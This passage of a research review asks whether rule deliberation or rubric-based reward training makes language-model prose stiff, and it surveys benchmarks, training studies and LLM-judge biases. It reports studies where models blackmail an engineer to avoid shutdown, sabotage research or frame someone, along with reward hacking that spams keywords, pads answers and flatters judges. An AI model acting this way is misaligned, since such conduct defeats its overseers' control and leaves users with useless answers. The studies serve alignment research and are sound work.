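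Those were models from before developers trained models to reason. With current ones, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, found small benefits. They wrote 136 military scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, each with legal constraints such as a hospital near a target, and asked models what to do. The models had to recognise for themselves which parts of the laws of war applied, so this resembles reasoning about a specification learned in training. Five of the models had a reasoning mode:

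| | Legal compliance, reasoning off → on | Decision quality, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% → 94.5% | 0.84 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% → 91.5% | 0.79 → 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% → 89.1% | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% → 84.5% | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% → 42.4% | 0.19 → 0.20 |

(The decision scores without reasoning come from subtracting the published improvements.)

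On average, compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points and decision quality by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li, Wang and colleagues read the reasoning and concluded that it helped the models overlook fewer legal considerations by making them write these down, for example when checking that a target wasn't a protected site, rather than by making them better tacticians.

Compliance didn't lower decision quality, then, but the quality score came from a checklist and didn't assess the plan as a whole. Three LLM judges gave up to ten points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own troops, so the gain of 0.02 is a fifth of a point out of ten. When Li, Wang and colleagues took the experts' legal checklists away from LLM judges, the judges' agreement with human experts fell from 89% to 71%. That test covered only 27 scenarios, but it suggests that these judges would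 be poor at assessing a whole plan.

These studies suggest that how a model was trained matters more than whether it deliberates. Models that had learned to reason mostly followed rules better when they did so, and the clearest failures came from models that reasoned only because they were prompted to. This is closer to Montero's view of deliberation than to the Dreyfus brothers'. Deepthought-8B is an exception, since it was a reasoning model but still became less helpful when it had to reason about a long code. Deliberation should also be expected to improve rule-following in particular, even if it makes the prose worse.

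### Learning the reasons in advance

A developer might avoid the problem by teaching a model why the rules exist, so that it no longer needs to consult them. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, argues for a similar approach. Askell and colleagues grant that rules make a model more predictable, violations easier to spot and manipulation harder. But nobody can write rules for every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly will sometimes defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore keeps firm rules mainly for cases where a mistake would be very serious or where judgement might fail, and otherwise tries to explain its reasoning and rely on the model's judgement.

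Askell and colleagues also think that narrow rules can do damage beyond the cases they cover. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that wouldn't help the person. Claude might conclude from this that it is the kind of assistant that puts protecting itself ahead of helping the person it is talking to, which could make its replies more guarded on every subject. Training of this kind would explain a good deal of stiffness even if the model never reasoned about rules before answering. But this is a hypothesis, and the constitution includes no experiment that tests it.

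In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea at Anthropic. They put models in fictional situations where the models could further their goals by misbehaving, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples and counted how often it misbehaved.

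| Additional training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite based on the constitution | 19% |

The model learned far more from examples of good behaviour that included reasons than from examples of the behaviour alone, which taught it surprisingly little even when the situations closely resembled the test. The most efficient training data was advice to users facing dilemmas. About three million tokens of it matched the result of 85 million tokens of test-like situations, even though the user faces the dilemma in the advice, not the AI.

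Kutasov and colleagues got answers with reasons by adding instructions about values to the prompt, collecting the replies, and deleting the instructions before training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses the same method but trains the model to write the reasons in its chain of thought. Extended thinking was off in these training examples from Kutasov and colleagues, so the reasons were part of the reply.

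Claude still reasoned about a specification, but it did so while Anthropic was preparing the training data. For the advice, Claude drafted a reply, reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and revised the reply to fit that section better. Without this revision, most of the benefit disappeared. So reasoning over a constitution made the replies much better training data, at least for preventing blackmail and sabotage.

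These experiments measured misaligned behaviour. They did not test whether the advice sounded natural or whether users would have preferred the earlier draft. One published training example gives some cause for concern. The added instructions described the assistant as "deeply opposed to deception", and its reply includes a numbered list of its ethical obligations, beginning with the fact that it is "explicitly opposed to deception". This is a small but clear example of an answer repeating a specification's vocabulary. After training, a model might keep writing like that even without the instructions in its prompt. However, Kutasov and colleagues' comparison example, written without the instructions, was hardly more natural, since it opens with a bold heading and a numbered analysis.

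Another of their methods seems less likely to leave such traces. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. With enough of these texts, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The texts convey an assistant's values without giving the model replies to imitate, so they may be less likely to teach it a stock way of replying, though the experiments don't test this.

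## Training language models against explicit criteria

Developers often turn their criteria into a reward, as OpenAI does in the last stage of deliberative alignment. Training on that reward could make answers stiff even if the model never reasons about a rule.

Training against explicit criteria is a rival explanation for stiffness. If deliberation causes the stiffness, the harm should appear only when a model reasons about rules. If the training reward causes it, a trained model should give worse answers even when it answers directly and its prompt contains no rules (cell A of the four-condition experiment). Some training methods make the two causes hard to separate. *Writer-R1* (2026), for example, puts a rubric in the prompt and also scores the answer by it. But in most of the studies below, the model is never given the rubric.

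Most of them also use the same kind of reinforcement learning, which compares several answers to each prompt, usually 8 or 16, and favours those that score above the group's average.

### Requirements that a program can check

The simplest criteria are requirements like "use exactly five numbers". Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench, a test of 58 such requirements, and trained models to meet similar ones. They warned that a requirement can conflict with the request it comes with, as when a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Many models prioritize the recipe, but models trained on these requirements tend to prioritize the requirement. In a much more extreme case, a model was asked to find the best price for a flower shop's pots, in at least 972 words that included a list of keywords, and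 it wrote the keywords over and over.

Training also made responses to ordinary requests worse. It raised the IFBench score of Tülu 3 8B from 25.5 to 44.6 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval's general requests from 33.5 to 21.3. Deliberation can't explain that loss, because Tülu 3 8B is a chat model that answers directly.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the harm in five settings: two small Qwen3 models, each with thinking on and off, and Tülu 3 8B. On average, training raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. Average quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in every setting. When a prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function with no word used more than five times, one trained model answered only "config". Before training,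 the same model had met the requirement with a good explanation. Across prompts where a model had already met the requirements before training, quality fell by 1.26 points on average.

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the reward is missing. Call the request x, the requirements c and the answer y. The best answer is the one that is most probable given both the request and the requirements:

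p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) ÷ p(c | x)

The term p(c | x) is the same for every answer, so it makes no difference to which answer is best. After taking logarithms, the best answer is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term depends on whether the answer meets the requirements. The second is how likely the answer would be if the request had come without them. A program that checks requirements covers only the first term, so it gives "config" the same reward as a proper explanation, although hardly anyone would answer only "config" when asked what a function does.

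Thinking didn't make this harm worse. Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on ComplexBench, which has a separate score for how useful and factual an answer is:

| Usefulness score, before → after training | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.1 → 40.9 | 54.9 → 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 → 52.6 | 63.3 → 62.6 |

Both models lost much less with thinking on. The training settings also differed between the modes, so thinking may not be the reason. But the results are the opposite of what we'd expect if reasoning about requirements were the main cause.

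Adding the missing term to the reward led Qwen3-1.7B to repeat phrases, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, instead sets limits on how probable an answer is given the request alone, measured as an average log-probability per token. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the requirements and once without them. The probability of the first answer normally sets the lower limit, and that of the second sets the upper limit. During training, an answer between the limits earns a small bonus if it meets at least one requirement. An answer below the lower limit earns only the usual reward for meeting requirements, and one above the upper limit earns nothing.

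With CALIF, average constraint satisfaction rose to 34.64 and quality was 4.59, slightly better than before training. This protected quality but gave up more than half the gain in constraint satisfaction. Pyatkin and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they added a reward model that scored answers for general preference. Tülu's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but its IFBench score dropped back to 30.

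CALIF keeps answers close to what the original model would have written. That prevents answers like "config", but it probably wouldn't fix formulaic sympathy, since models assign high probability to formulaic phrases.

### When easy points make up for a missed decision

Rubrics can cover qualities that no program can check, such as whether medical advice is urgent enough. The usual reward is a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this reward on Qwen3 models with thinking off and no rubric in the prompt, so any harm had to come from training.

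In one test, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with about 1,800 words (10,890 characters). Physicians had written two criteria for this case, and the reply failed both. Any referral to emergency care should be clear and not buried in text, and the reply should either ask for missing details or give guidance for the likely scenarios.

The paper attributes failures like this to compensation between criteria. Because the reward adds up the scores for each criterion, a reminder to drink fluids can earn as much as correctly deciding whether someone needs a hospital, and it is far easier to write. A model that gets the decision wrong can make up the points with unrequested advice. The researchers found this incentive before any training, when they edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the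 reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it.

To measure the result, the paper separates coverage from appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that training never used, which ask whether the answer gets the decision right for this user. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were:

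| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, where a group counts only if all of it holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum of the criterion scores cut appropriateness by more than half while coverage rose, so the model would have seemed to improve if only coverage had been measured. Answers that were 42% shorter were barely more appropriate, so length wasn't the main problem. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and scoring the list as a whole recovered slightly more.

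ProRubric is the paper's own method. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, and adds a condition that makes the answer fail, such as delaying urgent care. A group's mark is the product of the marks within it:

mark for group k = q₁ × q₂ × …

where each q is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A single failure makes the whole product 0. Suppose (an invented case) that a rubric has four equally weighted criteria: say when to seek urgent care, ask the baby's age, mention fluids and mention a thermometer. An answer that omits only the urgent care earns 3/4 from a sum. If the first two criteria form one group and the last two another, it earns 1/2, and asking the baby's age is worth nothing without the advice on urgent care.

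The reward still adds the groups' scores together, so a model can still gain by writing more. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, and no version of the reward in the table brought appropriateness back to its original level. The size of the drop in appropriateness also depends on the judge. These scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another. A judge from the same family as the one used in training recorded a much smaller drop, from 78.0 to 69.8.

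### Stories and conversation

Results on medical advice are a poor guide to tasks such as writing a condolence note, and the same training gave very different results on other kinds of writing. Two LLM judges compared answers from before and after training with summed criteria, without being given any rubric. The last column of the table shows the change in a general appropriateness score, which covers whether an answer addresses the request first, suits the user, avoids padding and separates fact from uncertainty.

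| | Trained model preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Trained model preferred, GPT-5.6-luna | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34.3% | 6.4% | −28.9 |
| Science | 98.8% | 9.7% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 75.7% | 55.1% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 100% | 98.6% | +16.0 |

(The percentages leave out ties and pairs where the judge changed its mind when the order was reversed.)

On writing tasks, the judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. Out of 300 pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro never chose the original model and GPT-5.6-luna chose it four times. Both also preferred the trained model in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly. So training on summed criteria doesn't always make answers worse overall, and the writing result is strong evidence that rubrics don't inevitably make prose worse.

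The researchers don't know why writing improved. Unrequested material raised the reward almost as much in writing as in medicine, so there was still an incentive to add it. Perhaps a story or essay benefits from more development, whereas the parent of a feverish baby mainly needs to know what to do. If so, additions might harm a condolence note as they do medical advice, since one more suggestion can easily spoil it. Dialogue responses became less appropriate, mostly because of padding, which is consistent with this explanation.

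These preferences come from language models, and at least one of them seems to tolerate padding. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, but when it checked those answers for padding and repetition, at most 1% passed. Human readers may tolerate padding less. Comparing single answers also could not reveal whether the model reuses a template across many answers.

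Some evidence suggests that training on rubrics produces templated answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that many rubrics repeat general criteria, such as "well-organized", across prompts. A model could meet that criterion by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, and training would reinforce the habit each time. When they trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics in the standard way, its answers became less varied and more like templates. On science questions, scores from a stronger judge rose at first and then fell by 21.5 points, while scores from the judge used in training kept rising.

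To reduce this, they leave out a random selection of the criteria at each step of training, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, the fall shrank to 16.4 points, which is still large, and the answers stayed more varied. Of the studies covered here, this one comes closest to explaining stiff prose, and it involves no reasoning about rules. But its questions were about medicine and science, where a bulleted summary is more welcome than in a personal letter.

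### Scoring the list as a whole

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of using a rubric. In explicit aggregation, a judge marks each criterion and the reward is the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did best overall when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medicine and science. They describe fixed weighted sums as potentially "brittle", though easier to interpret.

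Dropping the rubric altogether did worse. These are the scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, after training with different rewards:

| What the judge had when giving one overall score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
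| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

HealthBench scores answers with physicians' rubrics, so the comparison favours training with rubrics. But the rubrics also helped judges of every size pick an answer that medical practitioners had approved over a deliberately worsened version. A rubric can therefore improve a holistic judgement if the judge uses it as a guide and doesn't simply add up the marks.

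The content of the rubric also mattered. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than a list written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues think this is because the general list left out what each question required. Rules about tone in a specification are similarly general. "Be warm" applies to every bereaved user but doesn't help a judge tell which reply suits a particular user.

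### Finding what the rubric left out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put more of the blame on missing criteria. They distinguish this problem from judging errors, such as giving credit to an answer that meets only half of a criterion. When a weak judge graded medical answers, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits early in training and 65% later. With a strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

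The other problem remained even with the strong judge. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise, less relevant and worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because their rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular things and contained little about what to avoid.

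They also found a sign that models absorb a rubric during training. They had each model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. This difference shrank as training improved a model, so the model behaved more as though the rubric were always there. An experiment that adds the rules to such a model's prompt may therefore underestimate their effect, as with a memorized policy.

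If the problem is missing criteria, a developer could look for them during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called OnlineRubrics. At each step, another language model compares answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into new weighted criteria, and adds them to the rubric before the next update. Eight comparisons per prompt yield about eight new criteria.

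For example, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide might reward any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. An answer would get full marks whether it added an irrelevant fact about solubility or the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing answers can reveal both differences. Some of the criteria found this way, such as one against "over-specification and over-enumeration", directly targeted padding. Others could presumably target self-praise, which *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists with flattery and verbosity as ways that models exploit judges.

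Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday requests and tested it on AlpacaEval, whose length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

| | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| One overall score, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus new criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 |
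| Plus new criteria from comparisons with the previous version | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The human-written rubric raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but did not change the length-controlled win rate, so its apparent benefit came with longer answers. The new criteria improved both measures, but the length-controlled win rate rose by only two or three points.

Rezaei and colleagues support their method with a proof that assumes an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of many criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. Under this assumption, the gap between the training update the model gets and the correct one is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so each criterion a developer adds with the right weight lowers this limit. But Zou and Xu deny that quality is a sum in fiction, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* denies it in medicine. If good advice on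 fluids can't make up for missing a medical emergency, adding up the scores would give the wrong reward even with a complete rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents itself as a correction to Mahmoud and colleagues, but one of its experiments partly supports them. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the criteria still summed, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as when they regrouped the original criteria. With the extra criterion and a single score for the whole list, it reached 44.1. Both the choice of criteria and how they are combined therefore affect appropriateness, and changing both improved it more than changing either alone.

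The two repairs are also similar, because the extra criterion brings a judgement of the whole answer back into the score. A judge can't tell whether an answer suits the person asking by looking for one sentence. The training judge wasn't very good at this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the original model's answers that had failed this criterion and found about half of the failures unjustified. A better judge might recover more of the loss.

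For emotional support, the right weights depend on the person. A grieving user who wants to talk needs a different reply from one who wants to know how to close a bank account. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to train a model to write a new rubric for each conversation. The model earns one reward when its rubric gives a higher score to the reply that people preferred, and another when the rubric puts the most weight on the kind of support most common in that reply. The model thus learns what to put in the rubric from people's judgements of whole replies, so a developer doesn't have to guess how much a list of suggestions should count.

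## Whether reasoning helps those who judge the output

Most experiments on reasoning and writing rely on LLM judges. If reasoning changes texts in ways those judges favor more than human readers do, the experiments make reasoning look better than it is. Judging is also a test of whether deliberation helps. An LLM choosing the better of two condolence notes is in much the same position as the women who chose posters, and writing out reasons could bring its choices closer to people's or move them further away.

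### Seven readers and a judge

An LLM judge can differ greatly from human readers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story by a reasoning model and one by a model from the same company that answers directly. Seven students of English and psychology chose the better story in each pair without knowing which model wrote which. An LLM judge scored each story from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as authenticity and empathy, and the story with the higher average counted as its choice.

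| | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (ordinary effort) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

All three of the readers' results are compatible with no preference. The two columns aren't quite comparable, because a judge that always sided with a narrow majority of readers would also score 100%. But siding with the majority can't explain the DeepSeek pairs, where readers leaned towards V3 and the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 cases.

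The researchers had picked this judge because its scores agreed fairly well with people's ratings of an older set of stories (a correlation of 0.64). Those stories differed more in quality, so they were easier to agree on. In a September 2026 version of the paper, readers' agreement with one another was about 0.72 on the older stories and 0.07 on the new ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reasoning models tended to write shorter sentences, and the judge gave stories with shorter sentences higher marks for engagement (a correlation of −0.70). Readers also tended to prefer the story in each pair with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.59).

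GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in far more than reasoning, so the study is weak evidence about how reasoning affects a story. It is much better evidence of bias in the judge. A bias this strong could easily produce the gains of about 1% that reasoning models showed on writing benchmarks.

### Choosing between two competent texts

Judges do well on many tests because one of the two answers contains a mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (not the paper on image models with the same title) tries to remove such cues from its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, which came out in October 2025. Twenty models wrote responses in 51 genres, including eulogies and letters of apology, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request. Trained annotators then gave each remaining response a single score from 0 to 3, where 1 meant correct but written to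 a rigid template and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart.

This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones. Since a rigid template earns a low score, the benchmark comes close to testing whether a judge can recognise stiff prose. The responses were only loosely matched for length, though. In English, the preferred responses varied in length about three times as much as the others, so length may still have been a clue.

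A standard reward model reads a response and returns a number, without writing anything. Such models get about 95% right on the objective tasks of RewardBench, an established test. Here they averaged 52.7%, when guessing would give 50%. Another kind of reward model writes out its reasoning before it judges:

| Share of pairs judged as people did | Chinese | English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 51.2–55.6% | 46.8–62.6% | 52.7% |
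| Three reward models that reason first | 50.3%, 62.6%, 73.3% | 56.8%, 62.5%, 81.8% | 64.6% |
| Fourteen general-purpose LLM judges | 42.0–62.7% | 46.4–68.7% | 53.9% |

(The average for the reasoning reward models is the mean of the six figures in that row.)

*Beyond Correctness* emphasises the 81.8%, which is one model's score in one language, and concludes that judging writing may require reasoning. Another reasoning model of the same size scored 56.8% on the same English pairs, lower than the best standard reward model. The models also differ in their training, and the paper doesn't test any of the reasoning models in a version without reasoning. Two of the standard models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genre groups, which looks like a copying error and makes the 52.7% a little doubtful.

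Among the general-purpose judges, reasoning ability was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.08). OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7%. This comparison is muddled too, because the "standard" group includes two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and the prompt asked every judge to justify its choice.

*How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) has a cleaner design, though it covers only images. The same models rated the same images for creativity with and without reasoning, and reasoning didn't meaningfully improve their agreement with people. Reasoning seems to help judges more when there is something to check. In *Multi-Crit*, thinking improved judgements of verifiable reasoning more than those of open-ended answers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, small Qwen3 models did better on RewardBench with thinking enabled,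 and giving the non-thinking versions rubrics, examples or reference answers generally didn't close the gap.

These results don't contradict Wilson and Schooler's finding that students who gave reasons agreed less with expert tasters. Both studies measure agreement with trained people, but the students had no training in thinking about jam, as Montero objected, whereas the successful reward models had learned to reason about which response is better. The general-purpose judges, which weren't trained specifically to judge prose, showed no clear gain or loss from reasoning. To test properly whether the human finding holds for AI judges, an experimenter would have to run the same judge on these pairs with and without reasoning.

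### Reviewing a story on 14 criteria

Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, trained three small models to review stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words. The models had to score and comment on 14 aspects of creative writing, such as pacing, the ending and avoiding clichés. The researchers trained one version of each model to write the review directly and another to write a long reasoning passage first, made up of two larger models' separate assessments of the story.

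| | Reviews completed, direct → reasoning | Agreement with the reference scores, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.98% → 87.1% | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% → 85.9% | 0.52 → 0.47 |
| Nemotron-8B | 99.96% → 90.9% | 0.52 → 0.49 |

(Agreement is 1 when scores match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance.)

The drop in completed reviews comes mostly from models getting stuck repeating themselves while reasoning and never reaching the review. These loops account for 88.6% of the failures. One model repeated a sentence about a story's opening 703 times. About 96% of the loops occurred on three criteria that ask for lists, especially pacing, which requires listing every scene that speeds up or slows down time. The loops have little to do with taste, and a developer could presumably prevent many of them. When the researchers made word choice more random, the loop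 rate on a sample of 200 stories fell from 14.5% to 4.5%, although agreement also fell slightly.

The failure of judgement is much smaller, lowering agreement by 0.03 to 0.04. This may be a slight underestimate, because the stories that the reasoning models got stuck on were also harder to score. Training models to reason seems to cause part of the drop. When Liu, Bahja and Lee turned off reasoning in the Qwen3-8B model that had learned to reason, agreement on the same stories fell by a further 0.042. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in chat models, where training to reason caused the harm and reasoning partly offset it.

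One of the 14 criteria is how well a story's elements work together as a satisfying whole. With reasoning, agreement with the reference scores on that criterion fell a little in both Qwen3 models and rose in Nemotron, so there is no sign that reasoning is especially bad for judging the whole. However, the reference scores came from the two larger models, which agreed only weakly with each other, and no person rated any of the stories. The study therefore measures how closely a small model's scores match those of larger models.

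### Working out who is speaking

Reasoning models did better in *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In this test, a judge sees a line from a known character and a reply from an unknown one, and has to pick who gave the reply from four or five candidates. The dialogues come from novels, screenplays and filmed explanations by experts. Judges of role-play need this basic skill because they can hardly judge whether a speaker is in character if they can't tell who is speaking.

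Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scored highest of the models, at 68.8%. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, did much better than the related Qwen2.5, while a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained only a little. Twenty human volunteers did far better than any model, averaging 90.8% on questions that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong.

Reasoning can still lead a model to the wrong answer, as a published mistake by a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. In the passage, Harry Potter wonders to himself why Ron doesn't understand, and someone answers him. The model gave Hermione a 75% probability of being the speaker and Ron 10%, because it judged the reply too measured for Ron. It had compared the reply with the traits it could describe for each character and overlooked Ron's name in Harry's thoughts.

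Zhou, Zhang and colleagues think that good judges need to infer intentions and take a speaker's point of view, and the results suggest that training in reasoning helps with this. But each question has a correct answer, and a judge could identify the speaker every time without being able to tell whether the line was good.

### How teachers mark essays

Teachers have long had to choose between marking each criterion separately and giving a single overall mark. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that no list of criteria fixed in advance can capture the quality of a complex piece of work. Lists for essays usually contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he had once gathered more than 50 from published lists, and even that collection was incomplete. Markers think of some criteria only when they read a particular essay, and others may be impossible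 to put into words, as Polanyi held. Criteria also affect one another, as Zou and Xu argued about fiction. Six criteria form 15 pairs, any of which might matter to the mark.

He suggests a demanding test for a list of criteria. The list fails if anyone can find an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but not good. A formulaic condolence note is a plausible example of the second kind.

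Sadler based his account of marking on conversations with academics, and he acknowledges that overall marking has faults. A run of excellent essays can lower the mark of the next one, markers become more lenient or severe as they go on, and what they know about a student can sway them. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) says nobody has substantiated his claim that overall marks are more valid. Its review of earlier research found that neither overall nor analytic marking was clearly better in reliability, validity or benefit to students.

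Direct comparisons don't settle it:

- Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, randomly assigned 24 teachers to two ways of grading. Agreement was 66% with the analytic method and 46% with the holistic one. But "analytic" here meant grading each assignment before giving a final grade, rather than scoring separate criteria.
- Barkaoui (2007), in *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, found the opposite when four teachers marked 24 essays. They agreed more when they used a holistic scale.
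- Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, found no significant difference between the two kinds of score for the same essay. Experienced markers came closer to the final agreed grade whichever guidance they used.

Each of Chamberlain and colleagues' markers gave both scores, so they could have adjusted one to fit the other. According to Sadler, markers do this quite often, usually by changing the marks on the criteria until the total matches their overall impression. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers to think aloud while marking. The lecturers judged each assignment as a whole. Many ignored the written criteria, and the rest mostly used them afterwards to refine, check or justify a mark.

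So comparisons of the two methods may often compare an overall judgement with an overall judgement followed by filling in a form. An LLM judge that has to score every criterion before it reaches a verdict works in the reverse order. An experimenter could have it give an overall verdict first, go through the criteria, and then decide whether to change the verdict. If people agreed more with the first verdict than the last, deliberating over the rubric would be making the judge's verdicts worse.

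Asking about the wrong quality can lead a judge to choose worse text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), one small trained model chose scrambled text 60% of the time when asked which text was "more creative". Another seemed to take "creative" to mean "unusual". Asking which text was "better" avoided the problem.

### Sorting results by who did the rating

A sensible rule is to check who or what rated the output before asking how large an effect was.

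| Who or what gave the rating | Examples | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| People who don't know which model wrote the text | Yuan and colleagues' comparison of safe completion with refusal; the 60 pairs of stories | Claims about what readers prefer, within the question they answered |
| An LLM judge with no rubric | GPT-4's verdicts in *Thinking LLMs*; Zhao and colleagues' conversation scores | A tentative claim about overall quality, stronger if different judges agree |
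| A judge or program that scores separate criteria | WritingBench, CharacterBench, SpecBench, WARBENCH and IFEval | Claims about the listed criteria only |

The human ratings also have limits. Yuan and colleagues didn't ask their raters about naturalness, and the story readers had definitions of the five qualities. Judges without a rubric can disagree completely, as they did about science answers in the study of training on medical rubrics.

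A loss reported by an LLM judge may deserve more weight than a gain of the same size. If other judges share the story judge's bias toward the output of reasoning models, that bias alone could produce a small gain from reasoning, while a loss would have appeared despite it. On that basis, the drop in empathy that Tang and colleagues found when their role-playing model reasoned is more informative than the tiny gains on WritingBench, although human readers still need to confirm it.

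## Complaints about stiff prose from deployed assistants

Far more people judge assistants by using them than by taking part in experiments. Like raters in a good experiment, users read whole replies, but they seldom compare two replies to the same request, and they usually know which model they are using. Their complaints are therefore better evidence of what readers dislike than of what causes it.

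### From o1-preview to GPT-5.2

In September 2024, OpenAI showed human trainers anonymised replies from GPT-4o and from o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and asked which they preferred. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some natural-language tasks. On those tasks, o1-preview could have either lost to GPT-4o or tied with it.

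OpenAI had taught o1-preview to reason about its safety rules, but the prompts were difficult open-ended tasks, and most probably gave the model little reason to think about safety. The result fits the later finding that reasoning models gain much more in mathematics than in writing.

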